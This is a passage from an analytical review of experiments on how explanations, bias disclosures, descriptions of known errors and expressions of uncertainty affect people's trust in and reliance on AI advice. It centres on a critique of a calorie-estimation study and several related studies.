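In the two inconsistent categories, people pick the side they say they trust less. The outcome is good if that side did at least as well as the other, and bad if it did worse.

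This is a reasonable way to measure trust as defined, and it usefully keeps trust separate from reliance. But it is not the same as measuring whether participants follow right advice and reject wrong advice. If the AI guesses 143 and the participant leaves the box empty and sticks with 66, the round counts as appropriate trust because 66 is closer to 97, even though the participant loses ten points.

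Under this definition, whether trust counts as appropriate also depends on the result for a single dish. Someone who knows nothing about Burmese food might sensibly choose to rely on an AI with a good record. If the AI's estimate for that dish is poor and the person's own guess happens to be closer, the study counts the choice as over-trust, even though it was sound given what the person knew.

Rounds in which the participant and the AI made the same guess are even odder, because participants had to pick a side when their choice could not affect the score. These rounds count as either appropriate trust or inconsistency with a good outcome, depending on whether the box and the choice agree, even if the shared guess was wrong. The article does not report how many such rounds there were, but they cannot have been rare, since even random guessing would match the AI a quarter of the time.

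### Results for appropriate trust

Each group played 600 rounds, 15 for each of its 40 members. The rounds fell into the five categories as follows:

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Inconsistency, good outcome | Inconsistency, bad outcome | Under-trust | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 32.7% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 28.5% | 6.8% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 30.2% | 6.8% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
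| Fairness | 55.2% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Appropriate trust was clearly most common with the fairness explanation and about equally common in the other three groups. Mehrotra and colleagues confirmed this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of appropriate trust. The coefficient for fairness was 0.591 (p < 0.001), so the odds were about 1.8 times as high as with the baseline. The coefficients for honesty and transparency were close to zero.

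The effect is reliable but small. The regression's marginal R-squared was 0.021, so the type of explanation and the AI's mistakes together accounted for about 2% of the variation in whether participants showed appropriate trust in a given round. Adding stable differences between participants raised this to about 8%.

Mehrotra and colleagues also write that the explanations seem to have helped participants correct under-trust and over-trust, whichever principle they expressed, but their table does not support this. Under-trust was more common with the honesty and transparency explanations than with the baseline, and over-trust was least common with the baseline.

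Over-trust was highest with the fairness explanation, at 8.8% of rounds compared with 5.0% with the baseline. It could occur only with the four dishes that the AI got wrong, because it requires the participant's guess to be closer to the correct answer than the AI's. In those rounds, over-trust was about 33% with the fairness explanation and 19% with the baseline.

The regression found no significant difference in over-trust (p = 0.33). The gap of 53 rounds against 30 would be significant if every round were independent, but the rounds were not independent. Differences between participants accounted for most of the variation in over-trust, which suggests that a few people did it often and most rarely did. With 40 people in a group, two or three people who over-trusted often could produce the gap by chance. The result is a reason to look for over-trust in future studies of bias warnings, but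 it does not establish that the warnings cause it.

### Choices and stated beliefs

The article does not directly report whether the fairness group made better choices, but readers can work this out from its table. Participants picked the side that did at least as well as the other in every round of appropriate trust and every round of inconsistency with a good outcome, so adding these two categories gives the share of good choices. Adding appropriate trust, under-trust and over-trust gives the share of rounds in which the participant's belief matched their choice. The sums below are not in the article.

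| Explanation | Picked the side that was at least as good | Belief matched choice |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.5% | 59.1% |
| Honesty | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Transparency | 71.2% | 62.8% |
| Fairness | 77.0% | 72.8% |

Appropriate trust was 13.4 percentage points higher with the fairness explanation than with the baseline, but good choices were only 2.5 points higher. The other 10.9 points correspond to a fall in inconsistency with a good outcome. Participants in both groups picked the better side about equally often, but those in the fairness group were more likely to have said beforehand that they believed in that side.

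Even the 2.5-point difference may be an overestimate. Because of rounding or a small error, the published figures for fairness add up to 100.6% and those for the baseline to 99.6%. Counting the bad choices instead gives 25.1% for the baseline and 23.6% for fairness, a difference of 1.5 points. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

The measure of appropriate trust is sensitive to changes in the box alone. Suppose participants in the baseline group had made the same choices, but had changed the box to agree with their choice in one of every three rounds of inconsistency with a good outcome. Their appropriate trust would have risen from 41.8% to 52.7%, close to the fairness group's 55.2%, but nobody would have earned more points.

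Closer agreement between people's beliefs and choices may still be useful. If trust is a belief, someone who follows good advice while thinking they could do better alone does not trust the adviser appropriately, and they might stop following the advice when less is at stake. By this standard, the fairness explanation did improve trust, though that is different from helping people spot the AI's mistakes.

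It is unknown whether the explanation did that too, because the article does not report how often each group followed the AI on the 11 dishes it got right and on the four it got wrong. It also does not report how many points each group scored. *Code underlying the publication* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) includes the app that each group used but not the participants' answers, so anyone else has to work from the tables.

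Compared with the baseline, under-trust was 3.5 points lower with the fairness explanation and over-trust was 3.8 points higher. Neither difference is significant, but together they are a weak hint that the warnings mainly made people more willing to side with the AI, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

### Other explanations of the result

Length alone is unlikely to explain the result. The baseline explanation was less than half as long as the others, and a longer text might make an AI seem more careful or make participants spend more time on the question. But the honesty and transparency explanations were about as long as the fairness explanation, and appropriate trust was no higher in those groups than in the baseline group.

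The same comparison makes stated uncertainty an unlikely cause. All three longer explanations include statements of uncertainty, so if that were enough, all three groups should have improved.

The remaining explanation is something particular to the fairness texts, though not necessarily fairness itself. These texts describe specific problems, such as annotators who could not agree whether an item was meat, fish or a bay leaf, which might help someone who knows the dish. The researchers acknowledge that the texts were also perhaps a little more technical, which might make the AI seem more expert. One could test whether fairness itself matters by giving participants the same facts about the annotators without mentioning bias or fairness.

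The tick box is a more serious problem because participants could leave it empty, and the study treated an empty box as a belief that they were better than the AI. But they might have left it empty because they thought the two were equally good, were unsure, or had ignored the box. If they then picked the AI and it was right, the round counted as inconsistency with a good outcome. An explanation that only made people pay more attention to the box could lead to many of these rounds being counted as appropriate trust instead.

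Participants also had reasons to answer the box and the choice differently. One thought the AI was better at identifying a dish but chose themselves because it had been wrong about a similar dish earlier, which was a sensible reason to hesitate. Another treated the box as part of a game, saying they trusted the AI and then going against it to see what would happen, and planned to do so again if it worked. A required question with a middle option for "equally good" would have made the measure much easier to interpret.

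Because the AI was usually right, blind trust also scores well on this measure. Someone who ticked the box and picked the AI every time would show appropriate trust on at least 11 of the 15 dishes, or 73%, well above the fairness group's 55%. They would also pick the better side at least 73% of the time, about as often as the actual participants, who could draw on their own knowledge and the explanations. The researchers excluded one person who always picked the AI and finished in eight minutes. If that person had also ticked the box each time, their appropriate trust would have been above every group's average.

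The analysis also has a less serious, statistical problem. Before the regressions, Mehrotra and colleagues ran a chi-square test, which checks whether the five categories occur in different proportions in the four groups, and reported a value of 55.11 (p < 0.001). The published percentages reproduce this value only if each of the 2,400 rounds counts as an independent observation. The rounds are not independent, because each person completed 15 of them, and someone who ignores the tick box once will probably ignore it again.

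The article also seems to report the wrong value for Cramér's V, which measures how strong the association is. It gives 0.30, but the value for 2,400 rounds should be about 0.09, which is weak. Dividing by the 600 rounds of a single group gives roughly 0.30.

The main finding does not depend on this test. The fairness effect was still significant in the regression, which allows for differences between participants. However, the regression does not appear to allow for differences between dishes. Each dish had its own explanation, so a few especially informative fairness texts could account for much of the effect. Repeating the study with new dishes and texts would test this possibility.

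### How a declaration of honesty can raise trust

On the trust slider, the honesty explanation produced the largest increase instead. Participants set the slider 7.84 points higher with it than with the baseline (p = 0.015). The increases with the fairness explanation (4.06 points) and the transparency explanation (0.68 points) were not significant.

In the statistical model, honesty's 7.84-point advantage applies to rounds in which the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the advantage was 4.63 points smaller, or about 3.2 points. So the honesty explanation mainly reduced the loss of trust after a mistake.

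Across the experiment, trust fell by about 15 points when the AI made a mistake after a right answer, and by about 35 points when it made two mistakes in a row. Mehrotra and colleagues note in their 2023 poster paper that the honesty group's lead grew after the two consecutive mistakes.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that honesty produced higher trust than all the other explanations, but their regression only compares each explanation with the baseline. Honesty's lead over fairness was 3.8 points, not much more than the standard error of either estimate (3.2), so it could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that honesty raised reported trust above the baseline and that fairness may have done so too.

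Higher trust did not bring better choices. The honesty group picked the better side in 71.8% of rounds, compared with 74.5% for the baseline group. It also had the most under-trust, at 15.8% of rounds. These differences may be due to chance. The extra trust also didn't make people noticeably more willing to pick the AI when the AI was better. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had earlier found a similar mismatch between the trust people reported and the trust their behaviour showed. In their experiment, a model's accuracy affected trust more than whether it gave explanations.

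One possible reason honesty protects trust after a mistake is that admitting doubt prepares people for the mistake. An adviser who was "not entirely sure" has not broken a promise when the answer turns out to be wrong, while a confident adviser who makes the same mistake looks incompetent or careless. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the fairness and transparency texts also admitted doubt.

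Only the honesty explanation included a description of what the confidence figure meant and a statement, on every dish, that the AI cared about honesty. The description could have made the AI's doubt easier to notice and remember. Mehrotra and colleagues favour the statement as the explanation, partly because of the participant who noticed how often the AI talked about being honest and decided that it was. After a mistake, such a person could take an admission of doubt as a sign that the AI is bad at the task or that it is telling the truth about its limits. The repeated statement about honesty suggests that it is telling the truth.

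If the declaration works in this way, it can raise trust without giving people any information about the dish. The helpfulness ratings give some indirect support for this. Participants did not find the honesty explanation significantly more helpful than the others. It averaged 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the baseline. Honesty also still had an effect in the slider regression, which takes these ratings into account. So people seem to have trusted the AI more for some reason other than finding its explanations useful.

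This evidence is weak, though, because participants rated an explanation's helpfulness after reading it. Their ratings may partly reflect trust, so adjusting for them can distort the comparison.

Protecting trust from mistakes can be helpful. If an adviser is right three times in four, a person who abandons it after one error will probably do worse than one who keeps using it. But protecting trust would be harmful if the errors suggested that the adviser had stopped working well or had never been suited to the task.

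### The researchers' account and its limits

Mehrotra and colleagues think the fairness explanation made trust more appropriate by increasing it. They suggest that reading about possible bias took more mental effort and led participants to engage with the explanation more analytically. They cite Buçinca and others, who found that making people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, and a study in which students learned more from more demanding teaching. They also draw on the idea that people who cannot weigh all the relevant information look for advice that reduces their own bias.

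Participants' remarks fit more than one account. One participant used the AI's admission as the researchers had hoped. Neither the participant nor the AI could identify the vegetables in a salad, so the participant decided not to trust the AI and chose their own answer, which was right. Another, who had read the fairness explanations, reasoned that the data must be biased if the AI said so, and that this made the AI "more trustworthy than my common sense because I haven't seen the data". This participant treated a warning about the AI's data as a reason to defer to the AI. A third went against the AI, lost, and later followed it on a similar dish. That participant was learning from the results, which every group saw.

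The article reports no measure of effort, such as how long people spent on each explanation. If the fairness group thought harder, they should have made better choices and over-trusted the AI less. Their choices were barely better, and over-trust was, if anything, more common. The researchers' account could still be right about some participants, but the second remark suggests that people can also take an admission of bias as a sign of authority.

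Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Participants had to choose between themselves and the AI. People who work with an AI can often combine its answer with their own, for instance by settling on a number in between.
- The study did not examine why people made their choices. Some may pick an adviser to avoid responsibility if things go wrong, even when they trust themselves more.
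- Fifteen rounds allow learning and fatigue, and because the mistakes came in the same rounds for everyone, the researchers could not separate these effects from the effects of the mistakes.
- People rarely use an AI to estimate calories from a photograph, so the setting was somewhat artificial.
- Each principle appeared in only one form, and a different way of expressing honesty or fairness might have a different effect.

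In his dissertation, Mehrotra writes that the calorie study used a simpler idea of trust than his earlier theoretical work. That work defined appropriate trust through nested beliefs, in which the person and the AI each have beliefs about the other's beliefs. He left these out because they were too complex to measure in this task. This made the experiment possible, but it meant recording a participant's view of the AI as a single tick.

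### Later evidence

No direct replication of the calorie study appears to have been published. A later study on predictive policing by the same first author found that the format of an explanation did not affect appropriate trust, but it did not compare honesty, transparency and fairness.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, related experiment on whether telling people about an AI's limitations brings their trust closer to its real performance. They published their plan in advance and recruited 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

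The information about limitations came before the task. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with measures of the AI's actual performance.

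Only the disclosure of limitations had a reliable effect, and only on the ratings of individual cases. Ventura and colleagues compared the fifth group with the group that saw no examples. They found significant differences in calibration for three of six performance measures using trust ratings, and for four of six using estimates of accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the AI showed no effect after they adjusted for differences between participants, such as a general tendency to trust AI. This supports the calorie study's decision to measure trust after every dish, since a single questionnaire at the end might have missed the effect of honesty.

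On average, the set of cases people saw accounted for 31% of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the AI's real performance, while the disclosures beforehand accounted for 3%. Part of this difference is built into the calculation, because the AI performed better on some sets than on others. For the trust ratings alone, the figures were 6.4% and 5.4%.

Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Unlike the calorie participants, they did not see the correct answers, so they had little to learn from. They also did not choose between their own judgment and the AI's, and no text declared a principle. The experiment therefore cannot confirm or refute the effect of the fairness explanation, but the experiment's small effects are a reason to expect modest results from disclosure alone.

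## Explanations that reveal bias or describe known errors

People can adopt the bias of an AI that advises them. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on the leanings of language models, cites an experiment in which a racially biased AI recommended candidates. People who saw its recommendations chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose from each racial group at equal rates.

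People who are told that an AI is biased also need to know which of its recommendations to reject. In the calorie study, warnings about bias made little difference to participants' choices. Other researchers have revealed bias in different ways, or have told people which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong.

### Gendered words and perceived fairness

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiters who look for candidates online make similar judgments, and AIs that help them can make more mistakes about people whose job is unusual for their gender. Previous research had found, for example, that an AI misclassified women surgeons more often than men surgeons.

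The researchers trained two simple models with separate vocabularies. One used only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then chose 14 biographies for which both models gave the same recommendation:

| True occupation | AI's recommendation | Women | Men |
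|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 3 | 1 |
| Teacher | Professor | 0 | 3 |
| Professor | Teacher | 3 | 0 |
| Professor | Professor | 1 | 3 |

The AI was right about eight of the 14 people, and all six of its mistakes matched gender stereotypes. Every participant saw these recommendations. One group also saw highlights on the job-related words that had most influenced the model, another saw highlights on the gendered words, and a comparison group saw no highlights. Participants earned £0.05 for each right answer.

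After the last biography, the two groups that saw highlights rated the AI's fairness from 1 to 5, judging whether its procedures were unbiased and ethical and whether it was fair to use the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 in the group shown job-related words and 2.54 in the group shown gendered words. The two models had made the same mistakes about the same people, so one only looked fairer. The researchers warn that developers could exploit this by designing explanations that hide a model's use of gender, a form of what critics call "fairwashing".

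Highlighting the gendered words also made people reject more advice. The difference between the two kinds of highlight was 4.5 percentage points, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study from the University of Texas at Austin. Perceived fairness could explain this difference. Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest.

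The sizes of these effects are consistent with each other. Overrides differed by 21 points across the four-point range of the fairness scale, or about five points for each point of fairness. Gendered highlights lowered perceived fairness by one point, which predicts a rise in overrides of about five points, close to the actual 4.5.

But the experiment doesn't prove that perceived unfairness caused the overrides, because the researchers randomly assigned the highlights and not the perceptions of fairness. The random assignment shows only that the highlights caused both the lower ratings and the extra overrides. The researchers also asked about fairness only after the task, to avoid influencing people's decisions, so someone who had rejected half the advice might have rated the AI as unfair to justify doing so.

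A stronger test would keep the highlighted words the same and change only how fair it seems to use them. This should be possible, because earlier studies found that people object less to an AI's use of sensitive information when they learn that this use makes the AI more accurate or spreads its errors more equally between groups.

### Which recommendations people overrode

The extra overrides were not mainly of wrong recommendations. Participants classified 59.5% of the biographies correctly without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Someone who accepted every recommendation would have classified 57.1% correctly.

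People overrode correct recommendations significantly more often when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw no highlights (p = 0.012). Neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides. Among people who saw gendered highlights, this ratio was about the same whether they thought the AI was fair or unfair.

The choice of biographies explains why. Suppose a participant notices the gendered words, decides that the AI relies on stereotypes and overrides every stereotypical recommendation. She corrects all six mistakes but also rejects six right answers, so she gets eight of the 14 right, the same as if she had always followed the AI. She is right to suspect the AI, but she still has to work out from the rest of each biography which of the women labelled as teachers are really professors.

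The researchers created this even balance by including equal numbers of right and wrong stereotypical recommendations and leaving out biographies that were very easy for the models. With a different mix, overriding every stereotypical recommendation could have raised or lowered accuracy.

The gendered highlights changed how errors were distributed between men and women. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made this mistake less often for women and more often for men. Job-related highlights widened the gap. A recruiter who wants errors to fall equally on men and women might prefer the gendered highlights, although they did not help participants identify more professors and teachers correctly.

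In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations also failed to improve people's judgment of advice, but they made people follow the AI more often instead of less.

### Notices about a chatbot's political bias

People can also receive a bias disclosure before they see any advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who talked to ChatGPT about economics. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view, under instructions not to make up evidence.

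Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank screen;
- a general notice that AI can be biased despite its developers' efforts, and that people should not treat it as a definitive source on contested issues;
- a notice that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party the participant opposed;
- the same partisan notice, with details and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to that party.

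The general notice had no detectable effect. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale with a blank screen, 0.93 points with the partisan notice, and 0.86 points with the version about the head of OpenAI. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% with a blank screen and 22.1% with the strongest notice.

Participants who saw the strongest notice stayed engaged, writing more than the others and arguing more with the chatbot. This kept them closer to beliefs that economists reject, even though it resembled the critical engagement that supporters of disclosure hope for. If the economists are right, the notice increased under-reliance.

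It might also have protected people from bad advice, but the experiment cannot show this because the chatbot always argued for the economists' view.

Participants do not seem to have used the notice to judge particular arguments. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and the chatbot then argues against rent control. That argument should seem more credible, if anything, because a left-leaning adviser would not be expected to make it. Yet the partisan notices reduced persuasion even after the researchers accounted for whether a belief matched the participant's party. They also reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, although the researchers told the two groups opposite things about the same chatbot.

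General warnings are sometimes effective. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political attitudes by warning people that such systems can have motives to persuade.

### When people think the whole system is biased

Some people already believe that the AI is biased, so they don't need a notice saying so. This belief is common about predictive policing software, which suggests where officers should patrol. The software learns partly from records of past crime, and the police record more crime in places they patrol more heavily. If the software then sends them back to the same places, the records become even more skewed.

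In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of an explanation affects trust in this setting. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a location to patrol. They then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. They did not learn their score until the end.

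The AI's choice came either without an explanation or with one in text, visuals or both. The explanations showed the AI's confidence and how much each factor, such as past crimes or the weather, had contributed to the choice. They also mentioned unknowns and described a similar case, but included no warning that the crime records might be biased.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the officers' trust averaged 60.98 with the combined explanation and 41.23 with the other formats. The difference is large, but each format had only about three officers, and the researchers did not report a significance test. Among the other 180 participants, the format had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.479). They rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation, though the researchers wrongly treated all 1,440 ratings as independent.

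No format improved decisions or appropriate trust in either group. The officers chose the right location in about four of the eight rounds, and the others in about three. In the published design, the AI was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so both groups did poorly. The officers did about as well as if they had always followed the AI, and the others did worse.

Participants would have done better by following the notes in the four rounds where the notes described them as having long experience in the area, and following the AI in the rest. The notes were right in all four of those rounds, and this simple strategy would have given six right answers in total. The AI's trustworthiness, which the researchers based on how much data it had for the location, was not a useful guide in the same way. The AI was right in two of the four rounds in which they classed its trustworthiness as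 high and in two of the four in which they classed it as low.

These scores need some caution because the researchers decided which location counted as right in each round, and nobody knows where a patrol would have been most useful. The experiment can show whether people combined the notes and the AI's advice in the way the design rewarded, but not whether they would make good policing decisions.

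Participants' remarks suggest why explaining a single choice may not change a sceptic's mind. One officer wrote that using AI in predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong because you cannot train a system to do policing". Before the task, this officer rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.2 for all officers. Another remark, which gave the paper its title, was that explanations would not help anyone trust a "fundamentally biased system". Other officers objected that AI lacks human intuition or rarely captures how criminals think.

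Learning that crime records contributed, say, 40% to a recommendation does not help much if the records are skewed. The explanation can describe the calculation accurately and still leave out the problem with the data. A person may also reject the system's advice, even when the location is right, because they think the police should not use such a system. This would count as a mistake under a measure of appropriate reliance.

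The people with no police experience often deferred too readily to the AI. About 23% expressed doubts about it, but 12 people said they followed it when an explanation was hard to understand. One noticed that the military controlled a region, wondered how a police officer could judge it and concluded, "go with AI!" The officers more often described working out their own answer first, although they used the AI partly to confirm what they already thought.

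### Telling people where the AI fails

A disclosure can be much more specific than a warning about bias. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) used "behaviour descriptions" to tell people how accurate an AI was on the kinds of case that were difficult for it. Developers often know about such weaknesses but cannot easily fix them, because retraining may require expensive data and can cause new errors.

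The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with behaviour descriptions. Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI's answers so that most of its mistakes were in two difficult groups:

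| Items | Number | AI right | Example from the bird task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 | Birds from all ten species |
| Difficult, first group | 5 | 2 | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| Difficult, second group | 5 | 1 | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

A description appeared only with the ten difficult items. It might state that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of item, or that it confused two species 80% of the time.

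The advantage of a behaviour description over a general warning is easiest to see with numbers. The AI was right on 22 of the 30 items. Suppose a general admission of error leads one person to reject its advice on ten items at random, while a behaviour description leads another to reject it on the ten difficult items.

| Response to the AI's advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
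|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Reject a random third | 67% | 67% | 0 points |
| Reject the ten difficult items | 86% | 13% | 74 points |

Both people reject the same number of answers, but the second rejects seven of the eight wrong ones and only three right ones. A general admission can improve a person's estimate of how often the AI is right, but it can't help them choose between two recommendations unless they have some other way to tell which is more doubtful. A behaviour description can help them choose, as long as the AI is much less accurate on the cases described.

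### What people did with the descriptions

Actual participants benefited less than this. For reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, probably by 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. On birds, they also outperformed the AI alone. The gain was not significant for satellite images, which people already classified with about 90% accuracy on their own.

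However, the effect of the descriptions can only be isolated by comparing people who had the AI with descriptions to people who had the AI without them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups in any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The best evidence comes from a task in which people had to tell two woodpecker species apart. They did this fairly well alone, but significantly worse when they saw the AI's unreliable answers. People who also saw descriptions of the AI's known errors did significantly better than those who saw only its answers. The descriptions seem to have kept people from accepting the AI's wrong answers when they could have reached the right ones themselves.

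With the hotel reviews, descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the difficult items, which were reviews with fewer than 50 words or more than three exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Each review was either genuine or fake, so someone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right on seven of the ten difficult reviews. But people may be reluctant to reverse an answer when they cannot see for themselves what is wrong with it.

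In the bird task, a description named the two species that the AI confused, so participants knew which alternative to consider and could look for differences between the birds. Cabrera and colleagues recommend making descriptions "actionable" in this way, so that they help people decide whether to overrule the AI and what to choose instead. They also recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious errors, because people start to ignore constant warnings.

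The researchers also noticed that participants with descriptions relied more on the AI for the 20 ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. They suggest that the AI seems more reliable overall when its errors are confined to predictable groups of items. This would be useful, since a general warning could also make people doubt good advice. But the published tests mostly show that people with an AI, whether or not they had descriptions, did better on ordinary items than people who worked alone. This is weaker evidence that the descriptions themselves had an effect.

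Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI and of its helpfulness did not change significantly. The honesty explanation in the calorie study had the opposite pattern, as participants trusted the AI more but did not make better choices.

### Finding real failure patterns

Behaviour descriptions suited the simulated AI unusually well because seven of its eight mistakes were in ten items, and the interface told participants when they had reached one of those items. With a real AI, somebody first has to find such a pattern, and users may have to recognise for themselves when it applies.

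*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for groups of similar cases in which people tend to rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, and people study the descriptions in a short training session before they start work. In earlier work, the researchers had found that only half of participants could accurately describe such patterns for themselves, and that those who could did better at the task.

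The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in unclear images, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. Recommendations about when to use the model, shown without the training, worsened people's performance on these questions.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training failed with the language model. One possibility was that its mistakes had no pattern worth teaching. To check, the researchers sorted questions by topic or skill and calculated two figures for each group:

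coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Coverage is the share of the AI's mistakes that a warning applies to, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each right answer among the cases it applies to. A warning about "complex problems" might cover most mistakes but also discourage people from using many right answers. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the ten difficult items included 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes, so coverage was 88% and the error ratio was 7 to 3, or 2.3.

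Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if the model was wrong on at least one in three of the problems that fit it. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, they found five such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together covered 37.6% of its mistakes. They found only one for the stronger GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2%. Even a person who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning about almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's mistakes. Both models are now old, and developers would have to repeat the search for each new one.

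The automatic method used by Mozannar and colleagues also did not accurately recover the patterns that the researchers already knew about. Simply asking a language model to describe what the mistakes had in common came closer. Poor descriptions may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

The measure of success may explain another part. Stringham and colleagues measured how well people predicted whether the model would get a question right, and how accurate people and the model were together. Teaching people the model's failure patterns improved their predictions but not the joint accuracy. Someone can learn that a model is unreliable at a certain kind of algebra and still be unable to do the algebra. The warning doesn't help them in an experiment that accepts only a final answer, but in ordinary life they could ask a teacher or check the answer another way.

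## Language models that say they are unsure

A language model can express doubt about a single answer, for example by opening with "I'm not sure, but", even if developers haven't found a pattern in its mistakes that they can warn people about. In the calorie study, the honesty explanation combined this kind of doubt with a declaration that the AI cared about honesty. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested doubt without a declaration and compared two ways of wording it.

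### Doubt in answers to medical questions

The experiment had 404 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most people could not have answered these from memory, but participants could look things up. One group worked without an AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had adapted these from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. Half of the answers participants saw were wrong.

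One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two, the researchers added doubt to a random half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person wording like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal wording like "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
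| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | – | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and confidence, and it raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal doubt had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same directions. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the results do not prove that first-person wording is better. People without the AI did best, but the AI was no more accurate than chance.

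Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately. The table shows their accuracy figures converted into rates of agreement and adds d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong.

| Answers | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, no doubt on this answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
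| First-person group, doubt on this answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no doubt on this answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, doubt on this answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

The first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers than the plain group, without accepting fewer right ones. But most of this advantage was also present on answers where the AI expressed no doubt. Seeing the AI express doubt on some questions may have made people more careful with all of them, or this group may have been better at the task. The analysis was exploratory and the estimates come from separate statistical models, so comparisons between rows are rough.

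Doubt most likely helped by prompting people to check the answers. People in the first-person group said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of the doubted answers and 23.0% of the others. The doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed it at random, and blindly rejecting more answers would not have helped, because the AI was right half the time. Doubt would probably help less where people have no time to check or nowhere to look.

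Expressing doubt in the first person did not make the AI seem more trustworthy. On average, participants rated its ability, benevolence and integrity at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for plain answers, and their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. In the calorie study, the honesty explanation did raise trust. The tasks were very different, but these results would make sense if the calorie explanation raised trust by declaring honesty rather than by admitting doubt. Most participants in the medical study thought the AI voiced doubt because it could not answer the question. A few suspected that it was protecting its credibility or avoiding liability.

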